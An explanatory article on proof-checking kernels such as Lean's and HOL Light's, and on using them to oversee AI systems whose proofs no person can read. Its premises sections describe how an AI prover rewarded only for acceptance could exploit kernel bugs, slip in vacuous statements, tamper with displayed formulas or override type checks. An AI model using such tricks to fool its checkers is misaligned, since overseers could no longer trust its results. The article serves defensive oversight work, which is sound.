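# Proof-checking kernels and the oversight of superhuman mathematical reasoning

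## How a weak judge can accept a proof it cannot follow

A proof-checking kernel is a small program that decides whether a mathematical proof obeys the rules of a formal logic. It is the core of a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Computer scientists and mathematicians built proof assistants to catch human mistakes. Now that AI models prove theorems whose proofs nobody can read, kernels are also useful for overseeing AI. They may allow a weak judge, meaning a person or model that could neither find nor follow a proof unaided, to accept a result from a much stronger reasoner.

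A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers, shows how wide the gap between judge and prover can be. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released the argument only as source code for Lean. The code runs to about 17 million lines, and a written version would fill some 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). A day later, after running checks on the code, the non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, declared "full confidence" in the proof. *A claimed proof of the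 Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that those checks do not explain the argument. It also reports that a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, appeared at about the same time, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Mathematicians have long left difficult proofs to specialists, with mixed results. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, recall that Alfred Kempe's wrong 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for many years. Andrew Wiles found an error in his own first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve specialists refereed the repaired version. The classification of the finite simple groups took 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which were invalid. No researcher can verify everything, so most rely on authors they know and journals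 they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck". AI makes the bottleneck worse. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on theoretical problems and within weeks had more output than they could review in months.

Reading for plausibility is slow and, worse, lets through wrong proofs whose errors are too deep for the judge to find. If developers then train a prover on the judge's approval, they reward these proofs as much as correct ones, and a stronger prover can hide errors deeper. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) conceded in *AI safety via debate* that training a system to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". They also noted that people have belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Expertise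 helps, but first impressions can still mislead. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites an AI proof attempt that OpenAI first considered likely correct, then reassessed after experts criticised it.

One way to help a weak judge is to make the strong model write more clearly. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) studied whether training large language models to write solutions that smaller models can check also makes those solutions more legible to people. A person or weaker model still has to read the argument in that approach, whereas a kernel lets the judge accept a proof without reading it.

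### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that a person could in theory check one by hand, but that there are generally so many steps that the job is left to a computer. The idea predates computers, and de Bruijn, in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, traces it to Leibniz and Boole, who played with replacing thought by a kind of algebra but lacked the means to carry it far.

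A tiny example shows what such checking involves. The task is to derive "B and A" from "A and B".

1. A and B (the assumption).
2. B (from line 1, by the rule that "X and Y" yields Y).
3. A (from line 1, by the rule that "X and Y" yields X).
4. B and A (from lines 2 and 3, by the rule that X together with Y yields "X and Y").

To check line 2, a program compares the shape of line 1 with the shape that the rule requires. The program does not use the meaning of A and B, so the comparison is the same whether they concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function or the price of bread. Real systems have richer rules and real proofs have far more steps, but checking them requires time and memory rather than insight.

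Lean stores the proof as a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole derivation. For the example above the term is `And.intro h.right h.left`, where `h` stands for the assumed proof of "A and B". Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the kernel's task in these terms: a proposition is a type, a proof of it is a term of that type, and the kernel confirms that the term has the type. (Other systems, Isabelle among them, rely on a kernel that performs each step without having to keep the finished proof.)

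Formal proofs were rare for most of their history because people had to write them. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Human labour no longer limits the production of formal proofs, so a judge can reasonably demand that a capable model prove its theorem formally.

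### Why checking takes less ability than finding

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a standard model of this arrangement. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can verify. For example, finding a factor of 8051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. "Short" and "fast" mean that the certificate's length and the verifier's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

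To model human oversight, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast program *H*. Working alone, the judge can answer a question *q* only by computing *H*(*q*). If a strong agent supplies a certificate *x*, the judge can settle every question of the form "there exists an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", because the judge only has to recognise a good *x*, not find one. For mathematics, *q* is the theorem, *x* the formal proof and *H* the kernel. Freer and Subramanian compare proof checking to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it, and conclude that the search for a proof may be arbitrarily complex and unreliable.

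Proof checking fits NP only loosely, however, because NP limits the length of a certificate, while no computable function of a statement's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. Suppose a program could decide which statements Peano arithmetic proves. For any other program *T*, it could then decide whether the axioms prove that *T* halts. If *T* halts, a proof exists, since one can write out the run step by step. If *T* runs forever, no such proof exists, provided the axioms prove only truths. The first program would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* gives this argument. If a computable function *f* bounded the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement of length *n*, a program could decide provability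 by trying every candidate proof up to length *f*(*n*). Since no program can decide provability, for any computable *f* some theorem has no proof within the bound.

The gap between finding and checking is better established for formal proofs than for NP problems. In NP, the belief that finding is harder rests on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. For formal proofs, the gap is a theorem. In Barendregt and Wiedijk's formulation, whether a statement is provable is undecidable, while whether something is a proof of a given statement is decidable.

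Checking takes little computation relative to the size of the proof, but the proof may be enormous, so the judge may still have a lot of work to do. In some systems, even a few lines can set off a very long computation, because the kernel carries out calculations itself instead of requiring a written proof of each equation. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this the Poincaré Principle. If the kernel rejects a file, that shows only that the file is not a proof, and the theorem may still be true.

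### The de Bruijn criterion

A proof checker is a program, and programs contain errors. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn faced this objection early. He designed Automath, the pioneering proof-checking system, in Eindhoven in the late 1960s. Automath had no automation, so its users had to supply every detail. It eventually checked every proposition in Edmund Landau's primer on the construction of the real numbers.

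According to Barendregt and Wiedijk, de Bruijn's answer was that a verifying program only has to check that a proof follows a small number of logical rules, so it can be small enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect even when the proof takes up megabytes. Anyone who still doubts the verdict can run a different checker that they trust. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it offers this possibility of "independent checking by a small program". The name was in use by January 1998, when Barendregt proposed a foundation for mathematics with efficiently checkable proofs. Simpson (1998) relayed the proposal to a mailing list in *Barendregt's ideas on "computational f.o.m."*. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argued that the checker must be simple because complex products need tools to verify them, those tools need verifying in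 turn, and the regress stops only at a tool simple enough to examine directly.

In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) sees the criterion's main attraction as allowing somebody who absolutely distrusts a proof to write their own checker, so that they need to trust only that program and the logic. Paulson also distinguishes the script an author gives to the proof assistant from the low-level proof it produces, and the criterion concerns only the low-level proof. An AI's script may therefore be baffling or full of misleading comments without affecting the independent check.

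A kernel helps a weak judge partly because people can study it at their own pace before the superhuman proof arrives. They do not need to study it again for later proofs unless someone changes the program, whereas referees have to start again with each paper.

### The argument in four premises

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asked how a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could count as evidence for the theorem. Pollack separated the question of whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the stated formal system from the question of whether what it proves is the theorem in question. A finer division is useful when the proof's author is an untrusted AI. Let *M* be the claim the judge cares about, *S* the formal statement, and *F* the file containing the proof. The judge may conclude *M* if four premises hold.

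1. If *S* is true, so is *M*. The formal statement says what the judge means.
2. If the logic proves *S*, then *S* is true. The logic proves only truths.
3. If the kernel accepts any file as a proof of *S*, the logic proves *S*. The kernel implements the logic.
4. The kernel accepted *F* as a proof of *S*. The verdict in front of the judge really came from that kernel, run on that file.

By the fourth premise, the checker accepts *F*. It follows from the third that *S* is provable, from the second that *S* is true, and from the first that *M* holds. No step depends on the prover's ability or intentions, so *M* follows even if *F* came from a random-number generator or a model trying to deceive the judge. A language model can therefore serve as a fallible generator of candidates, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends, provided the checker works correctly.

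The prover's ability and intentions can still matter to whether the premises hold, because the third premise covers *any* file. A kernel that wrongly accepted one file in a trillion might serve human mathematicians for decades, because nobody would stumble on the bad one. A strong prover rewarded for acceptance searches for any file the kernel will accept, and if *S* is false, every such file is one the kernel should have rejected. The judge therefore needs the kernel to be right in the worst case, and a good average record is little assurance of that. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in Lean, described trust in a verified proof as "modulo" the correctness of the kernel's implementation. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) recounts one failure, in which Lean's kernel accepted a bogus AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

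The first premise is vulnerable in a different way, because a kernel cannot check what anybody meant. *Prove2Me* (2026), which presents a platform for collaborative formalisation, warns that an AI-written statement can be vacuous, omit a hypothesis or drift in meaning and still have a valid proof. If the prover chooses *S* as well as *F*, it can choose an *S* that is easier to prove than *M*. The obvious defence is for the judge, or someone the judge trusts, to choose *S* first.

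The fourth premise can be hard to establish for large proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. Paulson notes that a dishonest contractor might also tamper with how a system parses and displays formulas, so that the judge reads one statement while the kernel checks another. He regards precautions against this as close to paranoia, but he was writing in 2022 about human contractors.

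The second premise differs from the others because no prover can make a sound logic unsound, although a strong one could, in principle, discover that a trusted logic was inconsistent. Buzzard's test for AI-generated Lean code, which Torres summarises, consists of four questions. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves the one stated? Does the proof exploit a kernel bug? These questions cover the first, third and fourth premises but not the soundness of the logic, which working mathematicians generally take for granted.

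*The Industrialization of Noise* rejects the whole arrangement. It argues that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system underneath, and the language model's reasoning and translation. The judge must trust the first three, which the third and fourth premises cover, but the model's reasoning matters only if the model also wrote the statement. Even then, the judge can inspect the statement without retracing how the model found the proof.

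### The idea in AI safety

Writers on AI safety described this arrangement before any model could make much use of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle is a hypothetical AI that may output only proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and emits a single bit, after which thermite destroys it. Nobody reads the superhuman text, so the AI has almost no way to manipulate anyone. The idea comes at the end of a dialogue in which one speaker keeps restricting a question-answering AI and the other keeps finding ways around the restrictions. The second speaker concedes that this last version might work, but objects that it is useless for averting a catastrophe, because people seldom know exactly which theorem they need and most of the work is thinking up the statements. If the AI proposes the statements, it becomes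 more useful but regains a rich channel for influencing people. In terms of the four premises, the oracle is safe because people keep control of *S*, and this control also limits its usefulness.

Irving and colleagues treated checkable proofs as a first step beyond direct judgement. Their proposal, debate, has two AI agents argue in turn before a human judge, and in theory it reaches a class of problems, PSPACE, that contains all of NP. One of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. One agent names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake, the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the dispute narrows to a single inference that the judge can check without knowing what the words mean. The judge examines only that step and depends on an able opponent to have picked the right one. A kernel needs no opponent because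 it examines every step. Debate applies to more questions because nobody has to formalise them first. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that although a judge can verify that agents followed a mechanical procedure, people routinely reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

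## How a kernel checks a proof

Lean and Rocq give their kernels a finished proof term to check, whereas HOL Light and Isabelle use the LCF design, in which the kernel performs each step itself. Robin Milner devised this design for Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s proof assistant. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) lists the HOL systems, Isabelle and Nuprl as having a kernel but no stored proofs. PVS, Mizar and ACL2 have no kernel, so their users have to trust the whole program.

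### Checking a proof term

A type classifies expressions. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a test for evenness has the type of functions from natural numbers to truth values. Compilers use types to reject a program that passes text to a function that needs a number. Because Lean and Rocq treat propositions as types, their kernels can check proofs in much the same way. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each.

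Proof terms take only a few forms. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives a minimal grammar for Lean with six forms: variables, named constants from the library, functions, applications of a function to an argument, "for all" types, and universes, which are types of types. An implication is a "for all" type whose conclusion does not mention the proof of the premise. The kernel has a typing rule for each form.

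The term `And.intro h.right h.left`, which proves "B and A" from "A and B", leaves out details that Lean fills in before the kernel runs. In full, the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" for all propositions p and q is:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

Here `fun` introduces a function, `∧` means "and", and the @ signs mean that every argument is written explicitly. The term uses three library constants. For any propositions a and b, `And.left` has type a ∧ b → a, `And.right` has type a ∧ b → b, and `And.intro` has type a → b → a ∧ b. The kernel checks the term from the inside out.

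1. `h` is a variable. The kernel looks up its declared type, p ∧ q.
2. `@And.right p q` applies a constant to two propositions. The kernel substitutes p for a and q for b, which gives the type p ∧ q → q.
3. `@And.right p q h` applies that function to `h`. The function needs a proof of p ∧ q, and `h` is one, so the result has type q.
4. `@And.left p q h` has type p, by the same rule.
5. `@And.intro q p` has type q → p → q ∧ p, after the kernel substitutes q for a and p for b.
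6. The kernel applies this function to the results of lines 3 and 4. It needs a proof of q and then a proof of p, and it gets them in that order, so the whole expression has type q ∧ p.
7. The function that takes `h` to this expression has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p.
8. The outer function over p and q adds "for all propositions p and q".

The type on line 8 is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the term.

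Suppose the author swaps the last two arguments and writes `@And.intro q p (@And.left p q h) (@And.right p q h)`. At line 6 the function needs a proof of q but gets a proof of p. The kernel tests whether p and q are the same proposition up to computation. They are distinct variables with nothing to compute, so it rejects the term. If the author also changed `@And.intro q p` to `@And.intro p q`, every application would type-check, but the finished term would have type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject it when comparing that type with the statement.

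Substitution, as on lines 2 and 5, is easy to get wrong. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching kernel, gives the example formula "for all y, x = y". Replacing x with the variable z should give "for all y, z = y". Many kernels store a variable as a number that counts the "for all"s between the variable and the one that introduces it. If the kernel copies the number for z under the "for all" without increasing it by one, the number points to y, and the formula becomes "for all y, y = y". A kernel with this error could accept a proof that everything equals itself as a proof that everything equals z.

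### The LCF design

Paulson traces the LCF design to a shortage of memory. Milner's earlier system, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs. Dozens of researchers shared the computer it ran on in 1972, which could address little more than one megabyte. Milner decided that Edinburgh LCF would perform the steps of a proof but store only the theorems.

The system then needs a guarantee that a theorem in memory came from a proof. Milner used an abstract data type, a type whose values a program can create only by calling a fixed list of functions. For the type of theorems, those functions are the axioms and the rules of inference. The programming language's type checker rejects any code that tries to make a theorem another way. *Let there be HOL Light* presents a compact kernel of this kind in Haskell, which lets outside code read the parts of a theorem but not build one directly from such parts.

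In HOL Light, the proof about p and q is a series of function calls. The symbol ⊢ separates a theorem's assumptions from its conclusion.

1. `ASSUME` takes the formula p ∧ q and returns the theorem p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q.
2. `CONJUNCT2` takes that theorem and returns p ∧ q ⊢ q.
3. `CONJUNCT1` takes the theorem from line 1 and returns p ∧ q ⊢ p.
4. `CONJ` takes the theorems from lines 2 and 3 and returns p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p.
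5. `DISCH` moves the assumption across and returns ⊢ p ∧ q ⇒ q ∧ p.

Some of these functions lie outside the kernel and call its ten primitive rules. If a program gives `CONJ` its arguments in the wrong order, it gets p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q, which is true but useless. If it gives `CONJUNCT1` a theorem whose conclusion is not an "and", the call fails. HOL Light users write their proofs in OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and can add any code they like. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) points out that even incorrect user code cannot make the system produce a false theorem.

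Both designs depend on a correct core. An LCF kernel with a faulty inference function is unreliable, and so is a proof-term checker with a faulty typing rule.

### What a dependent type theory adds

Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which types can depend on values, as in "lists of length n". A kernel for this logic needs much more than the rules in the example.

The kernel has to deal with universes, which are the types of types. A type of all types, itself included, would lead to a contradiction like Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Lean therefore arranges its types in levels, with propositions at level 0 and each universe a member of the next. Library theorems often leave the level open as a variable, so the kernel has to compare expressions such as max(u, v) and max(v, u). Carneiro defines two level expressions as equivalent if they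 give the same number for every choice of the variables. Level expressions can also contain imax(a, b), which is 0 when b is 0 and max(a, b) otherwise. Lean uses imax because a claim about every member of a type is a proposition, however large the type. The kernel uses a separate algorithm to compare levels.

Inductive types add more code to the kernel. A user defines such a type by listing its constructors, the ways of building its members. The natural numbers have two, zero and successor. For each inductive type the kernel needs a recursor, a constant that provides both proof by induction and definition by recursion, along with rules for computing with it. For example, a function f defined by a starting value z and a step function s obeys f(0) = z and f(n + 1) = s(n, f(n)).

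Some definitions of inductive types would make the logic inconsistent, so the kernel must reject them. Suppose a type T had a constructor mk that turned any function from T to False into a member of T, where False is the proposition with no proofs. One could then define a function f from T to False by f(mk(g)) = g(mk(g)), and f(mk(f)) would be a proof of False. The kernel therefore checks that T does not occur on the input side of a function in a constructor's arguments. It also checks that the constructors' arguments fit the type's universe and that the recursor has the right form, and this part of the kernel has been a source of errors.

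Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean proof checkers on a common set of tests, has a tutorial series of 141 small tests for people writing a new kernel. Judging by the names listed in *Checker "official"*, tests 36 to 82, a third of the series, all concern inductive types and their recursors. This gives a rough idea of their share of the work.

The kernel also has to decide whether two expressions are definitionally equal, meaning that they compute to the same expression. Courant and Leroy (2025), in *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker*, give 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. Since 2 + 2 computes to 4, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 counts as the same statement as 4 = 4, so the one-step proof that 4 equals itself proves both. In general, if *a* has type *t′*, and *t′* is definitionally equal to *t*, then *a* has type *t*. The kernel may need this rule whenever it checks a function applied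 to an argument, as when it compared p with q above.

Definitional equality is narrower than equality in mathematics. Paulson's *Why not just use Lean?* gives the example of a type T that depends on a number, for which T(N + 1) and T(1 + N) are different types. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so N + 1 computes to the successor of N, but 1 + N cannot be computed further until N has a value. One can prove by induction that the two sums are equal, but they are not definitionally equal. Paulson explains this as a compromise. Full equality is undecidable, and type checking that relied on it would be too, so around 1990 the field settled on the weaker relation.

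Computing with numbers defined as successors of zero is impractically slow, since 1,000,000 would be a chain of a million successors. Lean's kernel therefore has built-in arithmetic for large whole numbers. The judge then has to trust both the arithmetic code and its agreement with the library's definition of addition. Lean4Lean, the kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, guards against a mismatch by checking that such built-in definitions are as expected, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

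Carneiro reports that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, partly because interactions between features of Rocq's kernel had repeatedly led to unsoundness. But for performance, the developers added large-number arithmetic, built-in projections (which extract a component from a structure) and nested inductive types, such as trees whose nodes hold lists of trees, to Lean 4's kernel. These additions introduced some soundness bugs.

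### How large kernels are

HOL Light's kernel is very small. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives its length as 430 lines, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) as about 400, including the code for types and terms. pqnelson, in *HOL Light*, counted 396 lines in the version of 12 September 2016, excluding 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments. A mathematician who can read OCaml could study the kernel in a few days.

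Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* also calls Lean's kernel small, but it is much bigger than HOL Light's. When Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked other Lean users how many lines of code they had to trust, Floris van Doorn estimated about 20,000 for the kernel. He marked the figure as uncertain and said that the kernel has no sharp boundary. He also did not think its developers had tried to make it as small as possible. He put separately written Lean checkers at 6,000 to 8,000 lines, including code for displaying formulas. Counts also depend on which files are included. According to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core file of one Lean checker written in Rust has over 1,000 lines, but the total passes 5,000 with the modules it imports.

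Rocq's kernel, like Lean's, is one of the larger ones. It does the same work as Lean's, but also handles modules and checks directly that recursive functions terminate, a job that Lean leaves to code outside the kernel. Isabelle's logic is closer to HOL Light's, though *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) notes that it has features HOL Light lacks, so its kernel has more to implement. Metamath is simpler than any of these systems. Its proofs consist almost entirely of substitutions into earlier statements, and a complete verifier fits into a few hundred lines of Python.

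A checker's size is only a rough guide to its trustworthiness. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines, including blank lines, but it covers only elementary arithmetic and nobody has proved it correct. Still, the difference between 400 lines and 20,000 matters for the de Bruijn criterion, because few people will read Lean's official kernel from end to end, while a sceptic could more realistically inspect or write one of the smaller checkers.

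### What checking costs

Checking ordinary mathematics takes little computation. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* reported that the official kernel checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 33.7 minutes of virtual CPU time, using 9.9 gigabytes of memory. The site calculates virtual CPU time by counting the instructions the processor executes and assuming a rate of 6 billion per second, so the figure represents about 12 trillion instructions and does not depend on the machine's speed.

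The input was a text file of 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines. Exported proofs are large because they spell out every expression and include everything a theorem depends on. James Hanson gives an example in the discussion thread of Breitner (2026), *Lean Kernel Arena*. The theorem that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1 has a one-word proof in Lean because the two sides are definitionally equal, but its exported version is 572 lines long.

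The kernel accounts for only about 4 per cent of Mathlib's build time, according to slides by Lean (2024). Typeclass inference, the search for facts such as "the real numbers form a field" that mathematicians leave unstated, accounts for 45 per cent. In *Mathlib as a PC benchmark*, Dvořák (2025) reports that a full build took 6.5 hours on a laptop and 15 minutes on a fast desktop. A judge who receives finished proof terms can skip nearly all of this work and run only the kernel.

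Some proofs take far more time or memory to check than average, however. The official kernel takes 14 seconds to check a 110.6-kilobyte file from the Arena's performance tests, which is about 370 times as long per byte as it takes to check Mathlib. Another file, of 1.2 megabytes, takes 35.5 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory.

When a kernel is slow to check a proof, the usual reason is definitional equality. The textbook way to compare two expressions is to compute both completely and see whether the results match, which can waste a lot of work. Suppose a function F takes very long to compute. F(20) equals F(20), and it also equals F(19 + 1) because 20 equals 19 + 1, so neither comparison requires computing F. When the same function appears on both sides, the kernel can therefore compare the arguments first and replace the function by its definition only if they differ.

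Courant and Leroy show how this shortcut can make checking slower. Let K be the function that returns its first argument and ignores its second, and compare K(0, F(20)) with K(0, F(21)). A kernel that starts with the arguments computes both F(20) and F(21), finds that they differ, and only then replaces K by its definition to get 0 = 0. If it had started with the definition of K, it would have reached 0 = 0 without computing F(20) or F(21).

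Courant and Leroy measured how the order of comparison affects the time Rocq takes to tell two pairs apart. They used a function exp2, which computes powers of two by counting up one at a time. Rocq took 4 microseconds to find that the pairs (exp2 15, false) and (exp2 16, true) differ. With the components in the opposite order, it took 0.61 seconds, about 150,000 times as long. Rocq compares components from right to left, so it reached "false" and "true" immediately in the first case but had to compare exp2 15 with exp2 16 first in the second. Courant and Leroy did not use larger numbers because those overflowed the memory set aside for nested calls.

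Lean's official kernel is similarly faster on some proofs than on others. *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"* on the Arena is faster to check if a kernel compares arguments before unfolding definitions, and Lean's kernel passes it in 40 milliseconds, barely more than the 32 it takes for a trivial file. *Test "perf/discarded-argument"* is faster to check in the opposite order, and the kernel takes 169 milliseconds, although the numbers involved are smaller.

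No fixed order is best for every case, and the length of the two expressions gives no useful limit on the time needed to compare them. Even in a much simpler theory than Lean's, the time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Courant and Leroy propose trying the possible orders side by side and stopping as soon as one of them settles the comparison. Their method takes time at most exponential in the length of the shortest demonstration that the expressions match or differ, whereas a kernel with a fixed order has no such limit. But the method can be slower on some expressions. To compare one deeply nested expression with an identical copy, Rocq took 20 microseconds and the full version of the new method took 0.15 seconds.

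Making a kernel faster also makes it more complex. In *Test "perf/app-lam"*, each level of an expression contains two identical copies of the level below. A kernel that does not store the types it has already worked out does twice as much work at each level, so 40 levels would mean about a trillion repetitions. Any practical kernel therefore keeps a cache of earlier results, and the judge has to trust the code that decides when a cached result still applies. HOL Light avoids most of this because its kernel has no general rule that triggers a long computation. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 must carry out each step of the calculation as an inference. This keeps the kernel small but slows proofs that rely on heavy calculation.

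### When a kernel gives up

If a kernel runs out of time or memory, the judge gets no verdict but is not misled. A kernel that accepts a bad proof is far more dangerous, because a single proof of a contradiction lets the prover derive every statement.

The Arena's ranking reflects this difference. It sorts checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accepted, then by how many valid proofs they rejected, and then by speed on Mathlib. It treats a crash or a timeout as declining the test, not as a wrong answer. The official kernel was correct on all 247 tests that have a definite right answer. It ran out of time on two corner cases, each a file under 35 kilobytes, for which the site sets no expected result.

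A prover can often fix a timeout by splitting a long computation into intermediate steps or writing the expressions in a form the kernel handles well. A strong prover can run the kernel itself and search for a version that checks quickly. A deceptive prover gains nothing from a slow file as long as the judge treats a missing verdict as a rejection. But a judge who is tired of waiting may switch to a faster, less trustworthy way of checking.

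### Whether to keep the proof

Paulson thinks Lean and Rocq have no good reason to store proof terms. Both systems have a type of propositions for which any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, so no later theorem can depend on which proof the system stored. He calls the stored terms "giant terms that denote nothing" and thinks it absurd to use tens of megabytes on them when memory is expensive. He argues that an abstract data type already makes cheating impossible, and that a text people can read is more transparent than an object only a computer can check.

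Paulson is right about later theorems, but a proof term is also evidence that a proof exists. A judge can store it, send it to someone else and run a different checker on it. If developers later find an error in the kernel, they can recheck old proofs with the repaired version. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* adds that stored proofs let a user verify a single statement even if other parts of the system contain bugs. Paulson conceded in his earlier comparison of the two designs that an LCF system gives a sceptic no certificate to check independently, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel.

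Peano Lab's developers chose proof terms partly so that the final check would be separate from the software that builds the proof. A 2026 audit of a sister project, Lambda Lab, had found that four defects together led its interactive proof builder to report a proof of Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic, when it had none. Lambda Lab had relied on the proof builder's own report of success instead of a separate check.

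Stored proofs are especially useful when the prover is an untrusted AI. HOL Light runs a proof as an OCaml program alongside the kernel, and OCaml has a function, `Obj.magic`, that overrides the type checker on which the LCF design depends. An honest user has no reason to call this function, but a prover rewarded only for acceptance might, so the judge would have to ban such functions and trust that the ban works. With a proof term, the judge runs no program outside the kernel's control, and a checker on another machine can read the term as plain data.

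LCF systems can still record their inferences when needed. *Developments in Formal Proofs* reports that researchers automatically translated a proof that HOL Light's kernel is correct into two related systems, HOL Zero and HOL4, and checked it again there. So a judge can demand a proof that other programs can check with either design. Lean and Rocq produce one by default, while an LCF system has to keep a record that its kernel does not need.

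## Tactics, compiled code and the path from source file to verdict

People and AI provers rarely write proof terms directly. They write source files in a shorter, more readable language. A large amount of software then turns those files into terms for the kernel and displays the result, and the kernel checks none of this software. If the display is wrong, the fourth premise fails, because the judge sees an acceptance that did not come from the kernel or that belongs to a different theorem.

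### From source file to stored theorem

A Lean user might write the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p" like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

In Lean, the word `by` introduces a series of tactics, which are programs that each build part of a proof. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, describes the stages in which Lean processes a file containing such a proof. The consequences of an error depend on the stage at which it occurs.

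1. Parsing turns the text into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. An error in the proof can only make the proof fail. An error in the statement can produce a true theorem that differs from the one the judge reads.
2. Elaboration translates the syntax into the kernel's language and fills in what the author left out, such as which kind of addition a plus sign refers to. Errors have the same consequences as in parsing.
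3. Tactics run as part of elaboration. Here `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, and the `exact` lines supply a proof of each. The result is the term `And.intro h.right h.left`. A faulty tactic normally makes the proof fail.
4. The kernel checks the term against the statement. An error here can produce a false theorem.
5. Lean saves the accepted theorems in a file with the extension `.olean`, which other files can import. A program that tampers with this file, or with the list of theorems in memory that Lean copies into it, can add a false theorem.
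6. The compiler turns definitions into machine code. An error here has no effect on theorems unless a proof uses native evaluation, in which case it can produce a false one.

Lean takes each command through these stages before it reads the next one. A command can add notation, define a tactic or change what a symbol means for the commands that follow. Mathematicians find this convenient, but it also lets an untrusted author influence how Lean reads the rest of the file.

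Lean's kernel does not check termination, so the elaborator also rewrites recursive definitions in terms of recursors or other constructions that the kernel can check. A mistake in the rewriting could produce a valid function that differs from the one the author wrote. To guard against this, the elaborator proves equations that relate the new function to the original definition, and the kernel checks those proofs too.

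### Why a faulty tactic is normally harmless

If a bug made `constructor` put the two finished proofs in the wrong order, the kernel would reject the term, as in the earlier example with swapped arguments. The same applies to a tactic that runs a long search, calls an outside solver or consults a neural network. Lean's developers conclude in the manual's introduction that bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole".

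A recent bug in `grind`, one of Lean's most powerful automatic tactics, illustrates this protection. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026), `grind` could treat two ways of writing the same binary number as different numbers, and in one case it built a proof on that error. The kernel rejected the proof, so the user lost some time but no false theorem entered the library. An AI prover can therefore write its own tactics without the judge having to read them.

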